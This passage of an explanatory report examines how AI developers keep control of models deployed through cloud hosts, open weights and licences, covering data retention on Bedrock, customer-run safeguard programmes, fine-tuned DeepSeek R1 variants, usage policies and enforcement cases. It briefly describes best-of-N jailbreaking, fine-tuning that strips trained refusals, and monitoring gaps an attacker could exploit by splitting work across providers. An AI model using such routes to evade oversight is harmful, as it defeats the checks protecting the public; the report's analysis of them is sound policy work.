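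The details are not quite consistent. Anthropic requires storage for at least 30 days, but AWS promises at most 30. One AWS page allows staff to review any Fable request, but another mentions human review only for traffic that an automated classifier has flagged. A hospital or bank would want AWS to clear that up in writing.

Anthropic made a substantial concession in this change by handing the monitoring of Fable's traffic to AWS. It still requires the monitoring, but if a Bedrock customer breaks Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic can learn of it only from AWS or another outside source.

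### The case for keeping prompts

Anthropic argues for data retention because some attacks look harmless one message at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A filter that checks each message separately cannot connect these attempts. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as larger examples. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a simpler example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect.

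Stolen passwords are another problem, because an intruder using a bank's account looks like the bank until someone compares the activity with a record of what the bank normally does.

All of this is plausible, but Anthropic has offered little measurement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* refers to "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but gives no count of the attacks that the 30-day store caught and an immediate filter would have missed. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) provides better support, because OpenAI is a competitor with a strong commercial reason to call retention unnecessary. OpenAI agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, though it disagreed about whether the developer's staff need access to the content.

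### What customers objected to

Anthropic wrote in a risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

Under the June terms Anthropic became a sub-processor, a company that handles data on behalf of the customer's existing supplier. A regulated business therefore has to amend its data-processing agreements, update the list of suppliers it discloses, and check the legal basis for each use. US healthcare companies need a contract called a business associate agreement with firms that handle patient data. Many had one with AWS but none that covered Anthropic. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner who called the change "a deal breaker for us".

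European customers also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. AWS is American too, which weakens the objection, but under zero retention it had no stored prompts to hand over. Now a second company would hold a month of prompts that authorities could demand.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock had lost its main selling point, neutrality between customers and AI developers. "The broker is now a passthrough," he wrote. He also objected that AWS had released the new setting at the same time as the models, without notifying security teams in advance. AWS had given companies a way to forbid data sharing across all their accounts, but had put it in a subsection of the documentation. AWS also logged the setting's activity under a different event source from ordinary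 Bedrock use, so a company's existing alerts could miss an employee turning it on.

Anthropic's commercial terms on Bedrock forbid it to train on customer content, and it presented the retention purely as a safety measure. The documents do not support some people's fear that Anthropic would train future models on their prompts.

Most of the other objections were about who would hold and read the data, and hardly anybody argued that misuse should go unmonitored. Letting AWS do the review addresses many of these objections, but it can make misuse harder to detect. AWS reviewers have to recognise new attacks on a model that a different company trained, and they presumably see only Bedrock traffic. An attacker who splits the work between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API would leave part of the evidence with each company. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because it argued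 that detection requires comparing activity across sessions and accounts.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a further compromise, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, 2026. It developed the programme with AWS, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Under EFS, prompts are still recorded, but the customer can keep the record in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this record for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any warning directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the record.

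A customer can choose any of three separate options: customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the programme, though the customer pays its cloud company for storage. None of the options changes how the model behaves.

This works well if the wrongdoer is an intruder or a rogue employee, since the bank wants to catch that person as much as Anthropic does. It works less well if the customer itself is the wrongdoer, because the warning then goes to the suspect. The arrangement's success therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic admits to the programme. Anthropic also keeps some protection, because its usage policy, immediate filters and enforcement systems still apply to eligible customers with zero retention.

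OpenAI previewed its own version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. The customer's content likewise stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys, and automated systems look for patterns across it. The main difference is that OpenAI also receives the type and severity of each alert, and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. It receives the prompts only if the customer chooses to share them, for example to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. Anthropic's announcement describes warnings to the customer but does not specify how much Anthropic learns from them.

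Anthropic announced EFS before it was ready, with a phased introduction planned for the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications. On Bedrock, this exception runs through December 31, 2026, after which AWS will again store all traffic for up to 30 days. Under an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic alone decided who was eligible, and AWS told customers to contact their Anthropic representative. Customers now apply through AWS, which assesses each request "in coordination with the model provider". Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

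### How Microsoft grants exemptions for OpenAI's models

Microsoft, the cloud company, makes these decisions for OpenAI's models in Foundry. Its filters, which it calls guardrails, check each prompt and answer as it passes through. Microsoft also monitors for repeated misuse. If it detects signs of this, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Software reviews the sample first, often using another AI model, and Microsoft employees may then review it too. These employees need a manager's approval for access, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, they are based there.

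All customers can adjust how severe content must be before a filter acts, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off or to make any change to abuse monitoring. Microsoft says only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. It may set stricter criteria for switching off abuse monitoring for some advanced models.

A customer approved for modified abuse monitoring gets something close to zero retention. Microsoft no longer stores the customer's prompts for human review, and the customer can verify this by checking that the `ContentLogging` attribute is set to `false`. Automated systems may still review each request as it is processed. If they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow or suspend the account and may ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without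 human reviewers. It accepts that loss for customers it has vetted, whereas Anthropic treated a similar loss as a reason to end zero retention for its strongest models.

Microsoft promises its customers that their prompts and the model's answers are not available to OpenAI, and an exemption does not change that. Microsoft also decides who is eligible for an exemption, and the published criteria give OpenAI no part in granting one. So a security company could be running a GPT model with the filters off, and OpenAI might not know unless Microsoft told it. The private contract between the two firms may require Microsoft to report such cases or follow agreed standards, but nothing public shows that it does. The model's trained refusals are the only OpenAI safeguard that certainly remains.

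### OpenAI's models on AWS

OpenAI's models on Bedrock follow much the same pattern, with AWS in Microsoft's place. According to OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 family, AWS controls accounts, regional availability and billing. Under the `default` or `none` settings, AWS does not share prompts or answers with OpenAI. AWS also lists itself as the seller of OpenAI's models, whereas Anthropic is the seller of Claude. The page that lists AWS as the seller has additional terms only for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so it may predate the others.

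For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, which it stores for up to 30 days and checks automatically. OpenAI says that AWS operators have no technical means of reading customers' prompts, except that AWS may move suspected child abuse material out of the protected system for review. A separate feature saves every response for 30 days by default so that the customer can retrieve it. Even with that feature off, AWS may still keep flagged traffic, but eligible customers can ask AWS for zero retention.

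AWS runs both models on the same service, but it stores all of a customer's Fable traffic by default and, for safety purposes, only the suspicious part of the customer's GPT traffic. Anthropic required the fuller record for Fable. OpenAI has promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models, so it can hardly ask AWS for a stricter policy than its own.

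## What can a developer control once another firm has the weights?

When a cloud company runs a model for its customers, the developer can still ask that company to change a filter or take the model down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A firm that receives the weights for its own use can run the model on its own machines with its own engineers, fine-tune it, combine it with other models, remove or add safeguards, and ignore later versions.

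OpenAI accepted a loss of control when it released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Businesses that download the models may have to build their own filters. OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts people send to copies on their own servers, but it offers a form for reporting content that breaks its policies.

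Some people value open weights for this permanence. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises gpt-oss-safeguard, a related model that helps websites moderate content, as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Permanence would also appeal to a deployer that has built a product on a model and then had the model change.

### Apple's private arrangement with Google

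A developer can also give its weights to a single firm under a private contract. Microsoft holds rights to OpenAI's weights under such a contract. The developer then knows who has the model, can require audits, updates or deletion in the contract, and can refuse to supply the next version. None of this prevents the recipient from altering its copy, but a large company that continues to need new models has a lot to lose by breaking the contract.

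Apple's deal with Google may be the most widely used example, if it does involve a transfer of weights. On January 12, 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). These models would power a more personal Siri and other features. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses for requests too demanding for a phone.

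If that description is complete, Apple runs the models, and either Gemini's weights or weights derived from them must be on hardware that Apple controls. AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data* supports this reading, since Google confirmed that it would operate under Private Cloud Compute and Apple's rules. Google then could not monitor what people ask Siri. If a model on people's phones turned out to be unsafe, Google would presumably have to ask Apple to replace it through a software update.

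Whoever tunes the models largely decides what Siri refuses to do, but the statement does not specify who that is. "Based on" could mean that Apple fine-tunes Gemini, that Google does it to Apple's specifications, or that Apple trains smaller models on Gemini's answers.

*Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. It also cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. That seems slightly inconsistent with a model that runs only on Apple's hardware, and it leaves unclear whether Google hosts part of the system. In January, the companies disclosed no financial or technical details, and they did not say whether Google's usage policies bind Apple, whether Google can insist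 on a safety update, or what happens to the derived models when the contract ends.

### Two versions of DeepSeek R1

Open release leaves a public record of what recipients do with a model, because many publish their own versions. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 avoided topics that the Chinese government censors. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* points out that this could affect ordinary business questions, such as what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

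Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer such questions and called the result R1 1776. It used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics but did not disclose where the model answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776*. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and found that R1 1776 performed on a par with the original. Perplexity describes no test of whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

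Microsoft set out to change both kinds of behaviour. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a version of R1 trained on about 350,000 examples covering topics on which people had reported biases, plus 110,000 examples from a public dataset that teach a model to behave safely and to decline some requests. Microsoft tested it in three ways:

- It put 3,300 prompts on blocked topics to the model, in 11 languages. The model answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1 1776, and Microsoft rated its answers as more relevant. (Microsoft's summary actually gives 99.3% as the share "blocked", evidently a slip.)
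- It tried 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set that covers chemical and biological threats, cybercrime and harassment, among other things. MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776.
- It ran general benchmarks, on which the model matched R1 and slightly beat R1 1776. Perplexity's version had become significantly worse at a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, which doesn't fit well with Perplexity's own finding that nothing had been lost.

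Each company evaluated its own model, Microsoft used an internal measure of relevance, and the harm test was small. Still, the comparison is useful because the two firms started from the same weights and made different choices. Both removed DeepSeek's political restrictions, but Microsoft also added restrictions on harmful content.

DeepSeek had no say in any of this. It had kept its training data private, which is why Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) class its models as open-weight and not fully open source. Perplexity and Microsoft could still find the restrictions by asking the model questions, and then train them away. Microsoft warns that its version may produce political content that conflicts with local law, and it leaves compliance to whoever runs the model.

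### Whether safeguards survive

A developer that publishes weights should expect some copies to lose their trained refusals, since fine-tuning can remove them cheaply or weaken them by accident. Williams and colleagues cite several studies of this from 2023 and 2024, and add that a modification can raise the risk by making the model more capable. A firm that improves a model's programming skills for good reasons might also make it better at breaking into computers. Further training can also strengthen safeguards, as it did with MAI-DS-R1. A deployer therefore can't infer much about a fine-tuned version from the original developer's safety results, and somebody needs to test it again. In some circumstances, whoever modifies the model is also legally responsible for the result.

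OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed that refusals would not last. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and chemistry, and separately in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own training tools. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model still fell short of "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the model's training data. Filtering should be harder to undo than a refusal, since an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

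OpenAI's test is a sensible one for a model that nobody can take back, and it gives better evidence than a count of how often the unmodified model refuses. But the result covers only the techniques OpenAI's staff had in 2025, and if somebody finds a better one, OpenAI can't withdraw the weights.

OpenAI's second argument for release was that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger, because it found that on most biology evaluations at least one existing open model already came close to the deliberately fine-tuned version. That may well have been true. But if every developer compares its model with whatever is already public, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and many small increases in danger could add up to a large one.

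### What the licences require

After release, the developer's remaining formal control is the licence. The table compares four.

| Model | Limits on use | Attribution | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Long list of banned uses; companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | "Built with Llama" on the product or its documentation; names of derived models must begin with "Llama" | Meta may terminate for any breach, and the user must then delete the model |
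| R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | None | Keep the copyright notice | No clause |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Obey the law | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Only patent rights end, if the user brings a patent suit over the model |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Obey the law; large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | Keep the notice; show "Kimi K3" in very large products | No clause |

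DeepSeek used the MIT licence and OpenAI the Apache 2.0 licence, both standard licences that programmers have used for decades to give software away. OpenAI also attached a usage policy, but its *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY* shows that the policy only requires users to "comply with all applicable law", which they had to do already.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate, and requires them to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over that use. The license's 700-million-user limit seems commercial, because it counts users only in the month before Llama 4 came out. It therefore applies to companies that were already that large, but not to a start-up that passes the limit later.

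Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans uses including military applications, weapons development, fraud and malware. It also forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". If R1 had come with such a term, DeepSeek could have argued that Perplexity and Microsoft broke it, because the term does not distinguish between safety refusals, such as declining to help with a weapon, and other refusals trained into the model, such as declining to discuss Taiwan.

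Meta has since used simpler licence terms. In August 2026 it launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models designed to run on a laptop, alongside an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supporting American open models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which has no list of banned uses and no 700-million-user limit.

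### Cursor and Kimi

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI found in March 2026 that even a modest licence condition can be awkward to enforce. Its earlier Kimi licences added one requirement to the MIT text, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the model's name.

On March 19 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its programming tool, and presented it as its own. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a user called Fynn intercepted the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed within hours that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a co-founder, Aman Sanger, calling the failure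 to mention Kimi "a miss".

Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion, very probably earned more than $20 million a month, so under the public licence it should have displayed the Kimi name. Moonshot could have demanded this or sued, but it congratulated Cursor instead. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), also said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". That partnership may have had its own terms on attribution, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke any agreement. Moonshot also had little reason to fight, since the affair advertised its model to programmers.

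Cursor's training shaped much of Composer 2's behaviour by launch. Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort and its own training for the rest. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5, describes how the company rewarded the model for good coding style and clear communication and penalised it for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. When the model developed odd habits, such as writing long stretches of reasoning into code comments, Cursor could add rewards to correct them.

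Moonshot AI changed its terms that July. The *Kimi-K3* licence keeps the requirement to display the name but waives it for anyone who gets the model through one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners". A company in Cursor's position could now legitimately leave Kimi's name off its product if Moonshot had certified its host.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned one of Meta's early Llama models into ChatBIT, a military chatbot intended to help with gathering intelligence and making operational decisions. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy.

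On paper, Meta was in a much stronger position than Moonshot. Its policy banned military use, and its licence allowed it to terminate the researchers' rights, require them to delete the model, and sue them in California. But none of these steps would remove the model from a computer in Beijing, and a Chinese military institute has little reason to obey a Californian court. Meta also had no logs that could have revealed the project. The public learned of it because the researchers had published a paper. A developer running the model on its own servers could at least have closed the account, if it had recognised the customer.

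The two cases suggest that the wording of a licence matters less than who the licensee is. Cursor has investors, American customers and a continuing need for good base models, so it would have had reason to take a complaint from Moonshot seriously even under a one-paragraph condition. The doubt about whether copyright covers weights also applies to all of these licences.

### Hosts as a point of control

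Large open models are hard to run, which gives developers back some control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is far too large for an ordinary company's computers, so most businesses that want it will rent it from a host. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, mostly at the same price as Moonshot, its developer.

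Moonshot's new licence for K3 concentrates on companies that sell access to language models. If such a company's corporate group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. The licence does not prescribe the agreement's contents, which could include fees, banned uses or monitoring.

A host's customers can face stricter terms than people who download the weights. Databricks, an American data company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build competing products and may suspend access immediately. The ban on competing products protects Moonshot, so Moonshot may well have asked for it. Hosts can also drop an open model. By early January 2026, no provider on OpenRouter had served Microsoft's version of R1 since December 12, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. A business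 without the hardware to run the model itself then loses access, much as if the model had been withdrawn.

For Moonshot, relying on hosts also brings a political risk. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that the new agreements tie a Chinese developer to American companies and so bring it within reach of American law. If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, its contracts with American hosts would clearly count as prohibited business. The government could then cut off most American customers by acting against a handful of hosts, though copies already downloaded would still work.

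## What do acceptable-use clauses forbid, and who enforces them?

A developer that keeps its model's weights can cut off a customer's access, which is a stronger threat than a lawsuit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish lists of prohibited uses and reserve the right to suspend customers who break these rules. Suspension works well against a firm with its own account at the developer, but much less well when a cloud company holds the account.

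### What the policies ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Anthropic's current policy dates from November 12, according to ConductAtlas, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old. All three policies ban child sexual abuse material, malware, fraud and monitoring people without their consent. They differ more on uses a customer might have a legitimate reason for.

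| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Banned, including conventional weapons | Banned, including software for targeting | No separate rule; bans content that facilitates violence or crime |
| Election campaigning | Banned | No general ban; bans deception, such as posing as a candidate | No general ban; bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
| Pornography for adults | No general ban | Banned | Banned |
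| Personal medical or legal advice | Needs appropriate involvement of a licensed professional | A qualified person must review it, and the recipient must know that AI was used | Bans deceptive claims of expertise |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Needs human review | A qualified person must review it, and the applicant must know that AI was used | Needs human supervision |

OpenAI used to go further. Until October 2022, it reviewed each application that firms built on its API and could block the launch. That November, it stopped requiring firms even to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead.

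OpenAI has since brought back prior approval for two groups. Customers need its permission to use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. "Model-access intermediary" platforms, which let other people reach OpenAI's models directly, also need permission. An ordinary app with a GPT model inside it does not.

### How a clause works

Anthropic's policy covers the end users of products built on Claude, but most of them have never agreed to anything with Anthropic, so it has to bind them through the deployer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer "and its Users" may use the model only in line with the policy. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 is more explicit. The customer must not permit its end users to break OpenAI's policies, and it is responsible for everything that happens under its account. ConductAtlas records that OpenAI revised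 the agreement effective January 2026, but the same clauses appear in a version for US government buyers that OpenAI (2026) approved that April, so they probably survived the revision.

A flow-down clause obliges a customer to impose the same limits on its own customers. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms come close to this, but they let the deployer choose the method, such as copying the list into its own terms of service, building a filter, or both. For one feature, Prompt-to-Voice, OpenAI's *Service terms* do require customers to bind their end users.

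The developer then needs a way to find out about a breach. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable requests for information, including about who they are and what they use the model for. This is weaker than a right to audit, since it does not let Anthropic inspect a customer's systems. OpenAI's agreement does provide for audit reports, but these cover OpenAI's own security, and customers may request one once a year.

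In practice, developers rely mostly on their own logs to enforce these clauses. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps Gemini API prompts, context and answers for 55 days and scans usage automatically. Authorised employees may look at a project with repeated suspicious activity.

Penalties usually start small. Google may email a customer to ask what it is doing, then limit its access, then suspend that access. As a last resort, Google may close the customer's access to Gemini "and other Google services", which would be serious for a small firm that keeps its email and documents there. OpenAI may first ask a customer to suspend an offending user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the customer is slow to act.

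Anthropic can suspend a business customer's entire access because one of that customer's users broke the rules. Even without misuse, it can suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for what the customer loses during the suspension.

Some customers negotiate different rules. OpenAI grants certain partners exceptions for particular uses, sometimes under written terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate, and it runs programmes through which security and life-science researchers can apply for looser filters. Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The published policies are therefore defaults, and outsiders cannot tell from them which customers have exceptions.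 Anthropic's terms for US agencies that buy through a reseller still include the usage policy, so buying through the government's usual channels does not by itself earn an exception. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits of this kind.

Finally, the contracts include indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Anthropic defends its paying customers if someone sues them because Claude's output infringed a copyright, but not if the claim is that they used a patented invention contained in the output. In return, customers defend Anthropic against claims that arise from their inputs or from a breach of the usage policy. OpenAI's customers also cover claims related to their applications, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Under OpenAI's service terms, its protection for outputs lapses if the customer switched off or ignored the relevant safety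 features. This gives deployers a financial reason to leave the filters on even when nobody is monitoring.

### One breach, four parties

Suppose a small company sells an app that helps people write letters and messages. The app runs on an older Claude model that the company rents through Google Cloud, without the 30-day storage that Anthropic requires for its strongest models. A user pastes in six months of his former girlfriend's social media posts and asks where she is likely to be on Friday night.

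Anthropic's policy forbids this, but the man has no agreement with Anthropic. He accepted the app's terms instead, so Anthropic's rules bind him only as far as the app company has passed them on. The terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for Claude on Google's cloud, which it may have since replaced, require the app company to use "reasonable efforts" to make its users comply. This is a weaker duty than the one OpenAI imposes. Google also bans tracking people without their consent, but its policy covers only the Google products that refer to it, so it may not apply to another developer's model.

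Claude may refuse. If it answers, the app company is in the best position to notice, because it can log the conversation and knows whose account it is, though a company with five employees may never read its logs. Google probably runs the servers, so it could scan the text. Under the 2024 terms, Anthropic receives usage data such as the volume of requests but none of the content, so it could not detect one question about Friday night.

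Only the app company can ban this man alone. Google can close the company's cloud account, and Anthropic can probably have the company's access to Claude suspended, but either step would also cut off everyone else who uses the app to write to their landlord. If either firm heard about the breach, it would more likely start by asking the app company what it planned to do. If the app company bans him, he can come back with another email address. Anthropic forbids people from evading a ban by opening a new account, but in this case it would not know his name.

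### FoloToy's teddy bear

Enforcement can be quick when there is no cloud company in between. The Singapore company FoloToy sold a $99 talking bear called Kumma, which used several firms' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had explained sexual fetishes in detail and then asked the supposed child which would be the most fun to explore.

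OpenAI suspended FoloToy in the middle of that month. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," a spokesperson told NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy withdrew all its AI toys and began a safety audit, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*.

OpenAI probably readmitted FoloToy within about two weeks of suspending it, but nobody has confirmed this or explained the conditions. FoloToy resumed sales of its teddy bear in late November after what it called a full week of review. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two GPT-5.1 models among the options in the web portal where buyers choose the bear's AI. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored access. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's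 website said the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The two reports could both be right, since buyers could pick from several models.

OpenAI had the technical means to see these conversations, but according to the public record, outsiders using the toy discovered the problem. One likely reason is that the text alone did not reveal a violation, since an adult who asks GPT-4o about fetishes breaks no rule. The conversations were a breach because the toy was meant for children. FoloToy knew this, but an automated scan of API traffic could not easily detect it.

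The suspension also covered only part of the bear's behaviour. Landymore reports that the bear gave advice on where to find knives, pills and matches in tests with a model from another developer, Mistral, which OpenAI could not switch off. If OpenAI had permanently banned FoloToy, the company could have continued using Mistral or Coze. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) were still pressing FoloToy for information the following February.

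### The chatbot that imitated a candidate

In January 2024 a political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, used an OpenAI model to create a "clone" of Phillips that talked to voters. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* recounts that OpenAI banned the account of the developer who built it, citing its usage policies.

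This case was easier than Kumma because the committee wanted voters to find the bot, so nobody had to search through logs, and because OpenAI's ban on campaigning applied regardless of the audience. OpenAI acted against the developer because the developer held the account. Anthropic's current policy might well allow such a bot, since an openly labelled imitation made with the candidate's approval would not obviously deceive anyone.

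### The Israeli military on Azure

OpenAI had much less control over a far larger user, the Israeli military. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft and OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that it obtained OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could then compare with the output of its own targeting systems. OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military, and pointed to its ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people.

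That answer was accurate as far as anyone knows. The military was Microsoft's customer, and Microsoft ran the servers and promises Azure customers that OpenAI does not receive their prompts. OpenAI therefore could not check whether an intercepted phone call had contributed to an air strike, and it had no account to close. It could have asked Microsoft to act, but neither company has published what Microsoft would then have had to do.

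Microsoft acted seven months later to enforce its own rules. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated by examining its own business records, not the customer's data. On September 25 it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because it does not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Although Microsoft ran the servers, it learned of the problem from journalists, and it kept the ministry as a customer. It did not say whether the disabled services included OpenAI's models.

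OpenAI's new approval rule for national security work would cover a case like this if it applied on Azure. That depends on OpenAI's unpublished contract with Microsoft.

### Would the terms hold up in court?

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a developer that sued over its terms might well lose. They start from the way software licences work. Copying a program without permission infringes copyright, so a user who breaks the licence's conditions loses the permission and can be sued for infringement. A developer can use that method only if it holds a copyright in what the user took, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does:

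- Model outputs have no human author, which US copyright law requires.
- An automated process also produces the weights, and the weights are functional, closer to a procedure than to a text.
- The code that runs a model probably is protected, but a user can replace it with other code.

The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. American courts usually hold people to terms they clicked to accept. But copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, and can do so even when copyright does not protect the material. Courts disagree about how far this principle goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that copyright law does not override a simple contract between two parties. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics site, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court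 saw the contract claim as an attempt to control the copying of lyrics Genius did not own.

Even a valid contract binds only the parties to it, so if a customer posts a model's answers online, a stranger who never agreed to the terms can train another model on them. Computer-crime law also gives the developer little help. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person with lawful access to a service is not hacking merely by using it in a way the owner forbids, and Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to call it hacking when someone gets around a model's refusals.

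They consider the ban on training competing models the weakest clause, because it restricts both copying and competition. They think narrow safety rules that have little to do with copying are more likely to hold up. OpenAI has nevertheless been strengthening the training ban. Its November 2026 policy presents the ban as a safety measure, on the grounds that a model trained on OpenAI's outputs may gain capabilities without the matching safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the ban covers models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's, however carefully they are built. It doesn't apply to a recklessly built model that competes with nobody.

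Henderson and Lemley also note that, as of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Licences for open image models forbid making intimate pictures of people without their consent, and many people have done so anyway. But San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, brought the suit Henderson and Lemley cite against websites offering the service. This evidence is weaker for business customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to private arbitration, where a developer could have enforced its terms against a deployer without the public hearing of it.

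The argument matters less for the largest deals. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which Henderson and Lemley discuss, the judge refused to let X use its standard terms to stop a company from collecting public posts, but said he was not considering "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A negotiated agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is that kind of contract. Promises to pay, such as indemnities, are also harder to challenge as attempts to create copyright-like rights by contract.

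### The power to cut off access

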